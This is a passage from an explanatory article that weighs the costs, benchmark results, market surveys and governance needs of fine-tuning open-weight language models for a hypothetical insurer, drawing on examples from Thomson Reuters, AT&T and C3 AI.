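6 × (31×10^9) × (400×10^9) ≈ 7.4×10^22 FLOP ≈ 52,000 chip-hours

At $2.43 an hour, one pass would cost about $126,000. This is only a rough estimate, because AT&T used different chips and has its own machines.

Organisations can easily leave evaluation out of the budget, and may then not notice that tuning has made their model worse. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, compares several tuned models with the models they came from. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which was tuned for law, scored below its base model on every measure. When the models could look up the law, the base model made an average of 2.9 searches per question and the tuned one made none. The score on those questions fell from 1.45 to 0.87 after tuning,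 and the citation score fell from 0.194 to 0.005. Another legal model, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, searched more often after tuning and gave better answers when it could look things up, so a buyer could not have told from the word "Legal" in a model's name whether tuning had helped.

Serving the model costs money every hour, whether or not anyone is asking it questions. One rented chip running all year would cost the insurer:

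8,760 hours × $2.43 ≈ $21,300

It would need a second chip if claims staff could not wait for repairs, which would bring the total to almost $43,000 a year. Running any model in-house involves this expense, whether or not the model is tuned. IT Brew reported in August 2026 that open models may be cheaper in the long run but can be expensive to set up, because a business has to choose a model, decide how to host it and test it thoroughly.

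Fine-tuning also adds security work, much of which continues after the 20-minute run has finished. OWASP says most AI security controls are familiar ones "unless you are training your own model".

An organisation also has to repeat the work with each new base model it adopts. C3 AI, which sells business software, has repeated its tuning for five generations of models as better open ones appeared. The insurer could reuse its cleaned letters, but would have to repeat the safety tests, the extraction tests and the comparison with its old model. If a better base model appeared every six months and each round took the insurer's engineer a month, keeping up would take a sixth of the engineer's time.

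### Is the result any better?

Tuning can be worthwhile when a company's knowledge is missing from public text. C3 AI has its own system for describing data, which general models had not learned. Lorica reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised that to about 60%, but each answer then took roughly two minutes. The insurer has less reason to tune, since general models can already write a polite letter about a car accident.

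Thomson is the best documented of the recent projects. The table shows some of the company's own results for the large version of Thomson, Qwen3.5-397B (the open-weight model it started from) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Base model | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| General abilities, average | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
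| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Robustness, a safety test | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | Not run |

Chen and colleagues say they almost completely eliminated the forgetting that usually comes with specialised training. Most of their tests support this, but coding, factuality and two of the three safety measures got slightly or noticeably worse. Their company had three dozen specialists and an evaluation for each of these abilities, so it could see the losses and decide whether they mattered. Its first, simpler attempts with adapters had improved the target tasks but made other abilities worse more generally.

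LawNext's *Thomson Reuters says its homegrown AI model now rivals the frontier labs* (2026) notes that these results are "entirely self-reported" and that the early comparisons were uneven. Thomson used extra computing time on some questions, though the company says this raised its average only from 0.787 to 0.789, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning. In another test, Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals had to search the web.

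When LawNext asked about that last test, the company said it had also given other models access to its legal content, using simpler search software. The four models in that comparison scored between 0.81 and 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one model that Thomson Reuters had not trained did better with the same documents. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the documents, and it may be the most useful result the company has released for an insurer deciding between retrieval and fine-tuning.

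Few outside opinions of Thomson Reuters' model are available so far. Exame's *Thomson Reuters investe US$ 40 milhões e lança modelo próprio de IA* (2026) quotes a law professor who generally preferred its answers on difficult tax questions to those of ChatGPT and Claude, but he gave his statement to the company. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer told Exame that he could not guarantee the model would make fewer errors than a general one. In October, Vernier noted in *Thomson Reuters entraîne sa propre IA juridique* (2026) that no independent evaluation was cited in an interview with two of the company's managers.

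Thomson Reuters uses its own model, Thomson, for 5 to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, mostly to analyse large collections of documents. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest. A cheaper model can save a lot of money on repetitive work such as reading thousands of contracts, though replacing the general models would be a bigger achievement.

AT&T has a similar reason to tune its own models. The Hungarian news site Infostart, citing the Financial Times, says the company processes 45 billion tokens a day and that its data chief considers its tuned open models at least as good as closed ones on the tasks they do. Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* adds that open models saved 80 to 90% in certain applications. The open models write all of AT&T's summaries of customer service calls and help find faults in its network.

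Sources do not quite agree on how AT&T's model OTel 2.0 ranks. Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, written for the mobile operators' association GSMA, puts it at the top of the association's leaderboard. Featherless' *Transforming telecom with AI* says that it came first on one test, of diagnosing network faults, while general models still lead the broad rankings. Neither source is independent, but the narrower claim seems more believable because Featherless offers the model to its customers and so had good reason to repeat the stronger one.

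The insurer could not expect to save as much as AT&T. If 200 handlers each sent the assistant 100 requests a day of 2,000 tokens, they would use 40 million tokens a day, less than a thousandth of AT&T's total. An 80% discount on such a small bill might not cover the cost of the second chip.

### How many organisations do this?

The European insurance supervisor's survey, in which 21% of insurers fine-tuned models, comes closest to an official count. It suggests that fine-tuning is a minority practice but not a rare one. In an older survey of 600 US technology managers, from 2024, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they had in production. The difference between the two figures does not measure growth, because Menlo counted models and the supervisor counted insurers. Menlo also owns part of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

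Neither survey gives a usable figure for pre-training, and no official statistics seem to separate all five arrangements. The projects Lorica describes suggest that even large technology companies prefer to start from another organisation's model weights.

Reports of a boom in open-weight models are about the use of these models, not about training. In August 2026 IT Brew described them as far from the norm in businesses, apart from some niches. An engineer at the consultancy PwC said he didn't see them "at scale", and an economist at Ramp, which processes companies' expenses, called the growth in spending on them "marginal but meaningful". Three months later *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reported that their share of the tokens passing through Vercel, a service that connects software to many different models, had risen from 7% in December to 56% in August.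 The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* reports a similar rise among US users of OpenRouter, a competing service, from 10% to 58% in a year.

It would be natural to conclude that the market changed between the first article and the later ones, but Vercel's 56% is a figure for August, the month of IT Brew's report. The sources were measuring different things. Ramp follows money, and open models are cheap. According to a supplier quoted by The Indian Express, some cost as little as a fifth of the price of the leading closed models. If that were true of all the open models on Vercel, their share of spending there would be:

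(0.56 × 0.2) ÷ (0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44) ≈ 20%

Vercel and OpenRouter also attract developers who want to switch between models, and a few heavy users can account for a large share of the tokens. A bank that contracts directly with one provider would not appear in their figures.

Most importantly, these services pass requests to companies that host the models. A developer who picks an open-weight model through OpenRouter is normally using a hosted model, without downloading or training anything. The rise to 56% may therefore include very little in-house use, and Gillin does not say how many of the models were tuned.

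AT&T's figures also mix these categories. The company's data chief has said in various interviews that open models accounted for 20% of its AI use in May, about 25% in August and 40% by early September, and he expects the share to reach 60% or more. He also said that AT&T tunes open models on its own data, but he didn't say what share of the total those tuned models handle. In *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, Holmes names Nvidia's Nemotron as one of the open models that AT&T plans to use more to keep its spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat. A company can do that without modifying the models.

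Running an open-weight model is clearly becoming more common, at least among developers and companies with large bills. Fine-tuning has probably increased too, because more organisations now have weights they could tune, but the evidence for that is mostly a list of companies. Improvements in open models also weaken one reason to tune them. Gillin quotes the head of DevRev, a software company that built its own test of business tasks, as saying that open-weight models are already almost as accurate as the leading closed ones.

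A director at the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that the businesses most interested in open models are those in heavily regulated fields that want to keep data on their own machines, and those with enough traffic to worry about its cost. The insurer belongs to the first group, and could get most of what it wants by running a ready-made model without changing its weights.

### Training as a service

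An organisation no longer needs its own chips or training software to tune a model. Reddit built its moderation model with Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and manages the machines. Lorica links to a CNBC report that puts the price at $100,000 a year. Reddit says its model missed fewer threats and replaced several older ones. $100,000 would be a lot for the insurer to spend on a writing style, but smaller services charge by the hour, and it could rent a single chip for a few dollars.

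The market for fine-tuning services is unstable. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and attackers breached Fireworks AI twice in October. Many other companies still sell these services.

A good training service can patch the training software and watch for intruders better than a small organisation can. The customer still has to do other jobs, such as checking the training data, which need a different kind of skill. The service will train on poisoned data just as it would on good data, and a successful job means only that the software did not crash.

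Thomson Reuters, AT&T and C3 AI could judge their tuned models because they already employed people who knew what a right answer looked like and had built tests around it. The insurer's claims handlers also know what a good letter looks like, but the insurer may have nobody who can design an extraction test or recognise that a model no longer refuses to invent a policy exclusion. Tuning has fallen in price much faster than these skills have, so cheap services probably bring in builders who can train a model but not check it, though nobody seems to have counted them.

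OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* advises organisations to ask, before starting an AI project, whether they have the right expertise. Builders used to have to answer that question because training was expensive, and anyone approving a $3 million run would ask who was going to be in charge of it. A manager can now start a $2.43 run without realising that it needs approval. The insurer could restore the check by requiring a named person in charge, a test plan and a testing budget before anyone uploads a claim file, however little the run costs.
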